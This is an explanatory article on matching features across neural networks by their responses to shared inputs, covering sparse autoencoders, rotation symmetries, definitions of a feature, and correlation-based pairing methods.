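# Identifying the same feature in different neural networks by the inputs it responds to

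## What is a feature, and why can its direction not be looked up in another network?

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. If a layer produces 512 numbers, each input has a position in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. (Language models produce one point for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, and many image models produce one for each patch of the picture.) Interpretability researchers try to work out what these points encode about the input, for example that a text is in French or that a curved edge runs through part of a photograph. They call anything a network represents about its input in this way a feature.

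Suppose someone has found the French feature in one language model and wants to know whether a second model has it too. Most interpretability researchers describe a feature as a direction in activation space, but comparing directions from two networks is meaningless until something else has linked their spaces. One group of methods therefore compares the inputs that parts of the two networks respond to.

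### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tied features to directions in a layer's activation space rather than to single neurons, because some neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several things with nothing evident in common. One such neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Many other neurons in the network respond to something nameable, such as curves of one orientation. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. To read it, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds up the results. A single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation space, is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

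Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote this picture out as a formula. If features 1, 2 and so on are present in an input with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and have the directions w₁, w₂, …, then the activation is the sum

a = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

The formula doesn't specify what qualifies as a feature, and researchers disagree about this. It also doesn't always hold. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, mentions language models that represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. Bereska and Gavves still consider the formula a useful simplification.

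The sum can include more features than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. In their opening example, a network stores five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. The features interfere with one another, so when one is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are rarely active together and interfere little. Superposition would explain the cat-and-car neuron, because if a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features.

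It also makes the directions hard to find, because they need not lie along any axis. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = Df + b

The encoder takes an activation a and computes a longer list f. E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then uses f to compute â, an approximation of a. Training makes â close to a while penalising the total size of f, so that most entries of f are zero on any given input. Each entry is called a latent. Its value is its activation on the input, and the matching column of the decoder matrix D is its direction. Researchers read the inputs on which a latent is active and, if these have something in common, treat the latent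 as a feature. The dictionary is specific to one layer of one network, and even there a second SAE trained from another random start can learn partly different latents.

### The universality claim

This effort would be more useful if different networks had the same features. Olah and colleagues proposed that they do and called this claim universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.) They labelled the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. The evidence was mainly that two kinds of low-level detector, one for curves and one for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, appeared in four vision architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). Earlier work had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but they did not think this established universality,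 because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate strongly and still be different features.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argues that the kind of science interpretability can be depends on how far universality holds. If it holds in its strongest sense, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look up its entries in each new model. If it mostly fails, they have to pick a few important models and hope these stop changing every year.

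In 2024, Bereska and Gavves distinguished a strong and a weak version of the claim. The strong version says that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks with similar tasks, data and training methods. The weak version says only that networks converge on analogous solutions, while the particular features and circuits may vary with the architecture or the random starting point. They saw evidence for the weak version but not for the strong one.

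A neuron in AlexNet and a neuron in VGG19 are both curve detectors because both respond to curves, regardless of their positions in their layers. An SAE latent's direction also cannot identify it in another network, though the direction is easier to mistake for the latent's identity because it is given explicitly.

### Why a direction does not carry over

Networks often differ in size. A direction in a layer with 512 neurons is a list of 512 numbers, and in a layer with 768 neurons it is a list of 768. Computing the angle between two directions requires multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, which is impossible when the lists have different lengths. Padding the shorter list with zeros would assume that each neuron in the smaller layer corresponds to the neuron at the same position in the larger one.

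This assumption is unfounded even for two networks of the same size. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, applies a function σ such as ReLU to each resulting number separately, and then multiplies by a matrix W₂. Reordering the hidden units, the neurons in the middle, with a permutation P turns W₁ into PW₁ and W₂ into W₂P⁻¹. *Flat oceans* (2026) proves that the output stays the same, because σ treats every coordinate alike, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and P⁻¹ in the next matrix undoes the reordering. Ten hidden units allow more than three million orderings with identical behaviour, so a label such as "neuron 17" is arbitrary. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that one can also flip the signs of hidden units in the gated layers of models such as Llama and Qwen. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes the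 same freedom for attention heads, the parallel components through which a language model moves information between tokens.

Where no function like σ acts on each coordinate separately, there is more freedom, and one can rotate the whole space. Suppose network A has a two-dimensional activation space. The first coordinate is 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the text is a recipe and 0 otherwise. The network's output is three times the first coordinate minus the second. Network B is a copy of A with every activation rotated by 90 degrees, so that (p, q) becomes (−q, p). To compensate, B's output is its first coordinate plus three times its second.

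| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B | Output of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| French news report | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| English recipe | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| English news report | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two networks are indistinguishable from the outside, but the direction for French is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. These directions are at right angles, with a cosine of zero, so by the angle test the two French features are unrelated. Applying A's direction (1, 0) to B's activations gives −1 on both recipes and 0 on both news reports, so in B it detects recipes, with the sign reversed, instead of French. Despite the rotation, applying each network's own French direction to its own activations gives 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the four texts in both networks.

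Real language models have a space of this kind. Most are transformers, whose layers communicate through a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through one set of matrices and adds its result back through another. Elhage and colleagues made the basic argument for word embeddings, the vectors a language model starts with. If one applies any invertible matrix M to the embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, the model computes the same function with different axes. In a whole transformer, the change of axes must also be compatible with the normalisation steps between layers. A common kind, RMSNorm, divides a vector by a measure of its length. A rotation R leaves lengths unchanged, so rotating before or after normalising gives the same result. (RMSNorm's learned scale factors can be moved into the neighbouring matrices.) *ARO* (2026) states the resulting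 theorem that if every matrix that writes to the stream is rotated by R, and every matrix that reads from it undoes R, the transformer computes exactly the same function. The same R must be used throughout the network, from the embeddings to the final output matrix. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) combines these rotations with the shuffling of hidden units, which also leaves the function unchanged.

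Rotation would not work on the hidden units themselves, because the activation function makes their axes special. Rotating (1, 1) by 90 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (0, 1), but applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (−1, 1). Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that the residual stream of trained models has one too, although in theory it should not. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Training may well favour some rotations over others, but that gives no reason to expect French on the same axis in two separate training runs.

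### How far a rotation goes in practice

The theorem concerns a network and its rotated copy. Networks from separate training runs are not copies, so experiments are needed to tell whether their activation spaces differ mainly by a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The nine versions have the same architecture but different random seeds, which determine their starting weights.

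McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one seed and applied it, unchanged, to the activations of the others. The score was explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction therefore scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Averaged over the other seeds, the scores ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 at different points in the network. From the third of the six layers onward, all were negative, so the SAE's reconstructions were less accurate than the mean activation.

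McCann next computed the rotation that best maps one seed's activations onto the other's (orthogonal Procrustes) and applied the old SAE to the rotated activations. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The pattern was the same in a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to match brackets. Across five independently initialised runs, scores were between −1.53 and −0.58 before the rotation and above 0.96 after it. Directions can change even within one run. An SAE carried between an early and the final checkpoint of a single Pythia seed scored −0.86 at the one layer McCann tried, and 0.73 after a rotation.

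This is a small study by an independent researcher, run on one consumer graphics card and using only 65,536 tokens of text for its Pythia SAEs. The failure of the unrotated SAE is better established than the recovery after rotation, which is harder to interpret because explained variance is a lenient test. On the toy model, McCann fed the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with a score of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation might therefore score well by matching only the overall shape of the two sets of activations, without matching any individual feature.

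A stricter test in the same paper measures whether each SAE latent is active on the same tokens when two seeds process the same texts. Without the rotation, the average correlation on Pythia was at most 0.08 at any point in the network. With it, the averages rose to between 0.25 and 0.44, still far below 1. A rotation accounts for part of the difference between two seeds, but on this evidence it does not turn one seed's dictionary into the other's.

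McCann draws the bolder conclusion that the rotation between two seeds is a uniformly random draw from all possible rotations. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix (no rotation at all), which averaged 31.99, where a random draw in 512 dimensions would give about 32. But the square of this distance equals 2·512 minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, so any rotation whose diagonal sums to zero gives a distance of 32, however orderly it is. McCann adds a test of the rotation's eigenvalues, which a cyclic renumbering of the axes could also pass, and rules out renumberings separately. In a summary post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists this claim first among those that need scrutiny, and notes that nobody has yet tried the experiment on models with ten billion parameters or more. Any large rotation is enough to make the case against comparing raw directions,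 whether or not it is uniformly random.

### What the rotation is fitted on

A map between the two spaces can carry a direction from one network to the other, but calculating that map requires running both networks on the same inputs. Let A₀ be a table of the first network's activations, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and let A₁ be the same table for the second network. After centring both tables on their means, Procrustes finds the rotation R that minimises the sum of squared differences between A₁R and A₀. It compares the tables row by row, so corresponding rows must come from the same token in the same text.

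The solution depends on the data only through the matrix A₁ᵀA₀. Its entry in row j and column k is the sum, over all tokens, of coordinate j of the second network times coordinate k of the first, so it measures how much the two coordinates rise and fall together on shared inputs. The singular value decomposition factors this matrix as USVᵀ, and the best rotation is R = UVᵀ. Shuffling the rows of A₁ would pair each token in one network with a random token in the other, so the entries would shrink towards zero and the fitted rotation would reflect only chance. If the networks have different widths, a rectangular matrix fitted by least squares can replace the rotation, but fitting it also requires knowing which activations belong to the same input.

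The shuffles and rotations act on the weights, so McCann tried to align networks by matching their weights, without using inputs. He searched over reorderings, rescalings and rotations in a version of the toy model whose runs shared their input and output weights. The best alignments left a mismatch of 0.26 to 0.30, against a threshold of 0.001 fixed in advance, but a rotation fitted on activations from a shared batch of inputs worked well for the same networks.

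## What does it mean to define a feature by its inputs?

Fitting a map between two networks requires running both on the same inputs, so one could also compare their responses to those inputs directly. For example, a unit in one network and a unit in another would represent the same feature because both respond to French text. A unit is anything that gives one number per input, such as a neuron, an SAE latent or a direction. Such a comparison could define a feature or only test for one, depending on what a feature is, and interpretability researchers use the word in several incompatible ways.

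### Three working definitions

Elhage and colleagues wanted "feature" to refer to the properties of the input that neurons and directions respond to. They found this hard to define precisely and considered three working definitions, each with a fault.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes too much. If "cat" and "car" are features, then so are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look more like mixtures of features. Elhage and colleagues meant something more fundamental that forms reliably across models.

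A narrower definition counts only concepts that humans can understand as features. It fits every available example, but it rules out anything a network has learned that people have not discovered. If AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, relies on a chemical structure that no chemist knows about, that structure should still count as a feature.

Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a feature in mind as a property of the input to which a large enough network reliably gives its own neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in a range of vision models above some minimal size. Elhage and colleagues call this definition slightly circular. It also doesn't help with features that researchers have only seen in superposition, which the paper says is the much more common case. A larger network might give each of these features its own neuron, but nobody has such a network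 to examine.

This last definition also makes universality partly true by definition, because a property that only one network represents would not count as a feature. Measuring how many features recur across networks requires a definition that can include features found in only one.

### A property of the input or a structure in the network?

Under all three definitions, a feature is something about the input. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also defines a feature this way, as a human-interpretable property of the input that a model's activations encode. For example, given the token "dog", a language model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

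Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability for AI safety, instead define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activation space, such as a direction. Its activation must predict a concept and causally affect how that concept shows up in the model's behaviour. They define a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be recognised in different contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. A concept in this sense is close to what Rai and colleagues call a feature.

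Other definitions are purely geometric and don't depend on what a feature responds to. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of a layer's representation a feature and treat its meaning as a separate, empirical question. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, look for a set of directions such that every activation is a sum of at most K of them and any two overlap by less than 1/(2K − 1), measured with an inner product adjusted to the model's own activations. For K = 10, the limit is 1/19, or about 0.05. Keeping overlap below the limit ensures that no other combination of K or fewer directions from the set can produce the same activation.

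The definition of a feature determines whether two networks can share one. If a feature is a structure in activation space, two networks cannot literally have the same feature, because their activation spaces are different. Their features can at most correspond to the same concept. If a feature is instead a property of the input, two networks can have the same feature even when they encode it along unrelated directions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, the feature vector as its direction, and the feature activation as a number for how strongly the pattern is present in a given input. Since feature vectors from different networks lie in different spaces, a researcher has to compare activations to find patterns that both networks encode.

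Even a single network may represent a concept with more than one structure. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. This doesn't show that the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal. Similarly, a match between two networks' refusal directions wouldn't show that their whole representations of refusal match.

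### Properties the network does not use

A unit may respond to a clear property of the input that plays no part in the network's own computation. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes this objection by distinguishing "features of the activations" from "features of the model". Suppose a network is given images of blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each kind of object, because then only one latent is active per image, instead of the two that would be active if colour and shape had separate latents. The SAE's "blue square" latent is easy to interpret, but the network never uses "blue square" as a single feature.

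If a second network trained on the same images also keeps colour and shape apart, an SAE fitted to it will probably learn the same four latents for the same reason. These would match the first four on every image but still misdescribe both networks. Regularities in the data can have a similar effect. In another of the post's examples, two input variables always fall on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as independent. The curve still appears in the network's activations, and it would appear in those of any other network that preserved both variables.

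When two units respond alike, that is evidence that both networks' activations distinguish the same inputs, but not that both networks use the distinction. Joshi and colleagues class evidence from observed activations as associational, meaning it shows that two things occur together. The usual way to test whether a network uses the distinction is to intervene on the unit's activation and check whether the output changes as expected. Barez and colleagues' definition requires such a causal effect, while a definition by inputs alone does not.

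### Why responses are comparable when directions are not

Let h(x) be a network's activation on input x, and let w be the direction along which someone reads a feature. The response is the weighted sum

r(x) = w·h(x)

Now replace every activation h(x) with Ah(x), where A is any invertible matrix. Besides rotating the space, A may stretch or skew it. To read the same feature, one has to replace w with

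w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

which is the inverse transpose of A times w. The two changes cancel:

w′·Ah(x) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah(x) = wᵀh(x) = r(x)

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) set out this rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They add that it also covers a shift of the origin, as long as the reading includes an offset to compensate.

The four texts from the earlier example (French recipe, French news report, English recipe, English news report) had activations (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the direction for French was (1, 0). If A turns (p, q) into (p + q, q), the activations become (2, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the rule turns the French direction into (1, −1). The new direction's responses to the four texts are still 1, 1, 0 and 0.

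Researchers also change what a model does by adding a vector v to its activations, which is called steering. Yao and colleagues point out that a steering vector follows a different rule, changing from v to Av. In the example, the vector that makes a text more French is (1, 0) both before and after the change, but the direction that reads French is now (1, −1), 45 degrees away. The two rules agree when A is a rotation, because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost at right angles in a single network, so "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous even within one network.

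The same invariance holds for the latents of a trained SAE. Yao and colleagues show that one can adjust the SAE's encoder and decoder to compensate for A, so that every latent keeps its activation on every input. But an SAE trained from scratch on the transformed activations may learn different latents, because training penalises squared reconstruction error and stretching the space changes which errors are large. Only rotations and reflections leave the error unchanged.

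The derivation shows only that comparing units across networks makes sense. It doesn't imply that any units from separate training runs will agree, because those networks are not exact linear transformations of each other. On n shared inputs, every unit produces a list of n numbers, its response profile, however wide its layer is. Numbers at the same position in different lists are responses to the same input.

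### How closely do two profiles have to agree?

In the table below, unit 1 belongs to one network and the other units belong to other networks. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| French news report | 6 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| French recipe | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spanish news report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
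| English news report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strictest criterion is that one unit's response is the same positive multiple of the other's on every input. Unit 2 meets it because its response is half of unit 1's on every text. The size of the multiple doesn't matter, because doubling a latent's activation and halving its decoder direction gives the same reconstruction.

A weaker criterion is that both units' responses put the inputs in the same order. Units 1 and 3 meet this criterion, but unit 3 responds half as strongly as unit 1 to the French news report and equally strongly to the novel, so its responses are not a constant multiple of unit 1's.

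An even weaker criterion is that two units exceed a threshold on the same inputs. With a threshold of zero, unit 4 meets this criterion with unit 1 because both are above zero on the same three French texts, but unlike unit 1, it ranks the news report above the novel.

The weakest criterion is that two units have the same top examples. Unit 5 has the same top two texts as unit 1, but it responds to the Spanish news report and not to the French recipe. It may detect prose in Romance languages.

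Each criterion can therefore hold even when the stricter one before it fails. Proportional responses guarantee the same ranking. The same ranking guarantees the same top examples and, if each unit may have its own threshold, the same set above it. But the same set does not guarantee the same top examples, because units can rank the set's members differently. If unit 4 had scored 9 on the French recipe, its top two texts would have changed but its set would not. Top examples still come last because they are the least demanding criterion in practice, where a researcher might compare only the top 20 tokens out of a million and leave the other 999,980 unchecked.

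Real units never match exactly, so researchers use graded versions of these criteria. The most common is the correlation between two profiles, which is 1 when one profile is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

The right criterion also depends on the feature. For a yes-or-no property such as being in French, it may be enough that two features are active on the same set of inputs. But *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some subset of the possible inputs, and the feature is active on that subset. One of the paper's examples assigns each integer token its value. A unit that responded equally to all integers would be active on the same inputs, but it would be a different feature because it would not distinguish 3 from 300.

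### Descriptions and similarity matrices

There are two other ways to compare networks through inputs. In one, a person or a language model writes a description of what a unit responds to, such as "text in French", and a score measures how well the description predicts the unit's activations on new inputs. If the same description fits a unit in each of two networks, one can treat the two units as the same feature. The description doesn't refer to any activation space, so one can try it on a model of any size.

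It is also coarse, since units 1 to 4 all fit "text in French" and unit 5 fits it with two errors. A good score doesn't show that the network learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores do not distinguish trained networks from random ones. Joshi and colleagues also hold that a description can predict a unit's activations without confirming what the unit does in the network.

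The remaining criterion compares whole layers instead of single units. It is useful for features that take more than one number to describe, such as the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Two networks could have the same circle rotated by different amounts. Comparing their axes one by one would then suggest a mismatch, even though the distances between the days were identical.

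One can record these distances in a matrix with a row and a column for every input, where each entry measures how far apart the layer's activations are for a pair of inputs. Neuroscientists call this a representational dissimilarity matrix. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that reordering the neurons or rotating the activation space leaves the matrix unchanged, so researchers can use it to compare brain regions, species and computer models.

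However, the matrix no longer identifies individual neurons. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the responses of individual neurons determine the matrix, but different sets of neurons can produce the same one. Suppose one network has a neuron for French, with activation p, and a neuron for recipes, with activation q, while another has neurons with activations (p − q)/√2 and (p + q)/√2. The second network's space is the first's rotated by 45 degrees, which preserves every distance. The two networks therefore have the same matrix, but no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other.

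The matrix can also change under a change of axes that leaves responses the same. When A turned (p, q) into (p + q, q), the cosine between the French news report and the English recipe rose from 0 to 0.71. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tested this on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Changing the axes of the hidden layer affected no predictions, but it changed the cosines between images by 0.13 on average.

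Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The average overlap (images in both lists divided by images in at least one) was 0.72. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about eight images, so about 16% of neighbours changed, not the roughly 28% Cain reports. This problem is less serious in a transformer's residual stream, which allows rotations but not arbitrary stretching.

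### The inputs in the sample

All of these criteria require activations, whether the researcher is recording a response profile, scoring a description or computing a similarity matrix. Unlike a comparison of directions, they line up the numbers by input instead of by coordinate. To record a response profile, the researcher still needs access to the inside of both networks and a unit to read in each, so any fault in how the units were found affects the comparison. For example, if an SAE has no latent for French, the researcher will not find a match for French, even if the network represents it well.

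The criteria are also about all possible inputs, but every test uses a finite sample. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) goes so far as to define a layer's representation as the table of its activations on a chosen set of inputs, so that a different set gives a different representation. Yao and colleagues make a related point about similarity matrices, which can agree on one distribution of inputs and differ on another. In the table above, unit 5 is identical to unit 1 if one leaves out the French recipe and the Spanish news report. (Some different properties coincide on far larger samples than this.)

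A small sample causes a more drastic problem if one is free to choose any direction in the second network. Put that network's activations on n inputs into a table H, with one row per input and one column for each of the layer's d dimensions. A direction w that reproduces a given response profile r has to satisfy

Hw = r

which is n equations in d unknowns. If n is no larger than d and the rows of H are linearly independent, a solution exists for every r, including a list of random numbers. In a layer with 512 dimensions, one could find a direction that perfectly reproduces another network's French unit on 500 texts, whether or not the layer encodes French.

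*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result for whole layers: a similarity measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation gives the same result for all representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Searching only a fixed list of neurons or latents removes the freedom to choose any direction, although a long list will still contain some chance resemblances. A fitted direction has to reproduce the profile on texts not used to fit it.

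## How are features in two models paired by their responses to the same inputs?

Two networks may have tens of thousands of units each, and nobody knows in advance which ones correspond. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) ran four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights on the same images, correlated the units' activations and paired the units that correlated most. Later studies, including those on language models, follow much the same steps and usually add a baseline for how high unrelated units would score.

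### Choosing the inputs

Two units can show agreement only on inputs that activate them, so the sample has to be large and varied. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, to compare the neurons of GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used only 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text for its main comparisons of SAE latents.

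Comparing an image generator with an image classifier takes an extra step, because a generator's input is random noise. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) generates images from noise while recording the generator's activations, then feeds those images to the classifier. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50,000 images spread evenly over the classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

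### Lining up tokens and patches

Language models from different developers often split the same text into different tokens. The year "1989" may be one token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. A response profile has one number per token, so the two models' profiles would have different lengths.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, align tokens by their text when two models split the same input differently. Their algorithm starts a window at the next token of each model and adds tokens to whichever window has the shorter text until the two texts match. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each window. If one model has the token "1989" and the other has "198" followed by "9", the algorithm pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". In these models a token's activation can draw on earlier tokens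 but not on later ones, so in the second model only the activation at "9" can reflect the whole year.

If the windows never match again, the algorithm keeps what it has aligned so far and drops the rest of the text. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this happened in 8 of 1,000 texts, mostly chats and texts with unusual characters such as curly quotation marks. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the algorithm to any number of models.

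Dravid and colleagues compare where the two models' tokens begin and end in the bytes that store the text, and keep only the boundaries that both models share. They then average a neuron's activations over the tokens between two shared boundaries. In the example, both methods treat "1989" as one position. If a neuron's activation is 0 on "198" and 6 on "9", taking the last token gives 6 and averaging gives 3. If the other model has a single token for "1989" and a neuron whose activation on it is 6, averaging makes the two neurons look less alike than they are. Taking the last token, however, misses a neuron that responds only to "198".

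Image models raise the same problem in two dimensions. A model that cuts a 224-pixel-wide image into 16-pixel patches has a 14 × 14 grid of activations, while one that uses 14-pixel patches has a 16 × 16 grid. Dravid and colleagues first remove tokens that don't correspond to a location in the image, such as the "class" token that some models use to summarise the whole picture. They then stretch the smaller grid to the size of the larger one by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new value as a weighted average of the nearest old ones.

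### Scoring a pair

The most common score is the Pearson correlation. If u and v are the profiles of two units over n aligned positions, with means μᵤ and μᵥ and standard deviations σᵤ and σᵥ, it is

ρ(u, v) = (1/n) Σₜ (uₜ − μᵤ)(vₜ − μᵥ) / (σᵤσᵥ)

Li and colleagues chose correlation because it doesn't depend on how large a unit's activations are. But it measures only linear relationships, so they repeated their matching with mutual information, which also picks up other kinds of dependence. The results were similar, and in the first layer seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same.

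A variant for SAE latents skips the subtraction of the means:

s(u, v) = Σₜ uₜvₜ / √(Σₜ uₜ² · Σₜ vₜ²)

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. Its values lie between 0 and 1 because latent activations are never negative.

One can also ignore the size of the responses and ask only where each unit is active. If F(u) is the set of positions at which u is above zero, the Jaccard overlap is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

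J(u, v) = |F(u) ∩ F(v)| / |F(u) ∪ F(v)|

The better match can depend on which of these scores is used. Suppose unit a belongs to model A, units c and d belong to model B, and the sample has ten tokens.

| Unit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Tokens 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each unit's responses to the 10 inputs add up to 6, so each mean is 0.6. The squares of each unit's responses add up to 20, and subtracting the mean from each response lowers this sum to 20 − 10 × 0.6² = 16.4. The products of a's and c's responses add up to 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 16, and the products of a's and d's add up to 4 × 4 = 16. Subtracting the means lowers both sums to 16 − 3.6 = 12.4, so both correlations are 12.4/16.4, or about 0.76.

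Units a and c are active on the same two tokens, so their Jaccard overlap is 1. Of the three tokens that activate a or d, only token 1 activates both, so their overlap is 1/3. For a yes-or-no property such as being in French, c is the better match for a. If the strongest response matters most, d is better, because a and d respond most strongly to the same token. Their correlations with a are equal because one large shared response counts for as much as two moderate ones.

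Leaving out tokens on which the units are inactive can reverse the result. If we drop every token on which either unit is at zero, only tokens 1 and 2 remain for a and c, and their correlation on those tokens is −1. Only one token remains for a and d, and a correlation needs at least two. Ognev and colleagues keep the zeros because they count it as a real disagreement when one model's latent is active and the other's isn't.

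Scoring every pair takes a lot of computation. GPT2-medium, one of the models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, has 98,304 neurons, so two copies have about 9.7 billion pairs. Scoring them all over 100 million tokens takes nearly 10¹⁸ multiplications. Dravid and colleagues process the neurons in blocks and store only each neuron's best candidates, which reduces memory use but not the number of multiplications.

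### Choosing the pairs

Given all the scores, one still has to decide which units to pair. Suppose each model has two units, with these invented correlations:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The simplest rule, best match, pairs each unit in model A with the unit in model B that scores highest with it. Here it pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The result depends on which model the search starts from. If it starts from model B, the rule pairs both B1 and B2 with A1.

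Under the mutual nearest neighbour rule, two units form a pair only if each is the other's best match. Only A1 and B1 qualify, so the other two units stay unpaired. *Rosetta Neurons* relaxed the rule to the five nearest neighbours in each direction, though Dravid and colleagues normally use one. To find neurons that three models share, they compare one model with each of the other two and keep only its neurons that have a partner in both.

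One-to-one assignment pairs every unit with a different partner so that the total score is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every combination. In the example, it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. The alternative, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, includes the best single pair in the table but totals 1.00.

The rules also produce different averages from the same data. Best match gives every unit its highest possible score, so its average is an upper bound for any one-to-one assignment. The mutual rule can average higher because it leaves out units without a mutual partner. When Ognev and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds, the correlation was 0.77 under best match and 0.87 under the mutual rule. Comparing scores from two studies therefore requires checking how each study chose its pairs.

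The differences matter most when one feature in a model corresponds to several in the other. Suppose model A has one latent for French, while model B has separate latents for French news, French fiction and so on. Each of model B's latents responds exactly as strongly as the French latent on its own kind of text and is silent elsewhere. Let m be the sum of the French latent's squared activations, and let mᵢ be the part of that sum from the texts that latent i covers. The product of the two profiles then adds up to mᵢ, and dividing by √m · √mᵢ gives

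s = √(mᵢ/m)

as Suvorikova and colleagues show. Two equal halves each score 0.71 with the French latent, and four equal quarters each score 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the French feature would count as shared in the first case and as missing in the second, although model B covers all of it both times.

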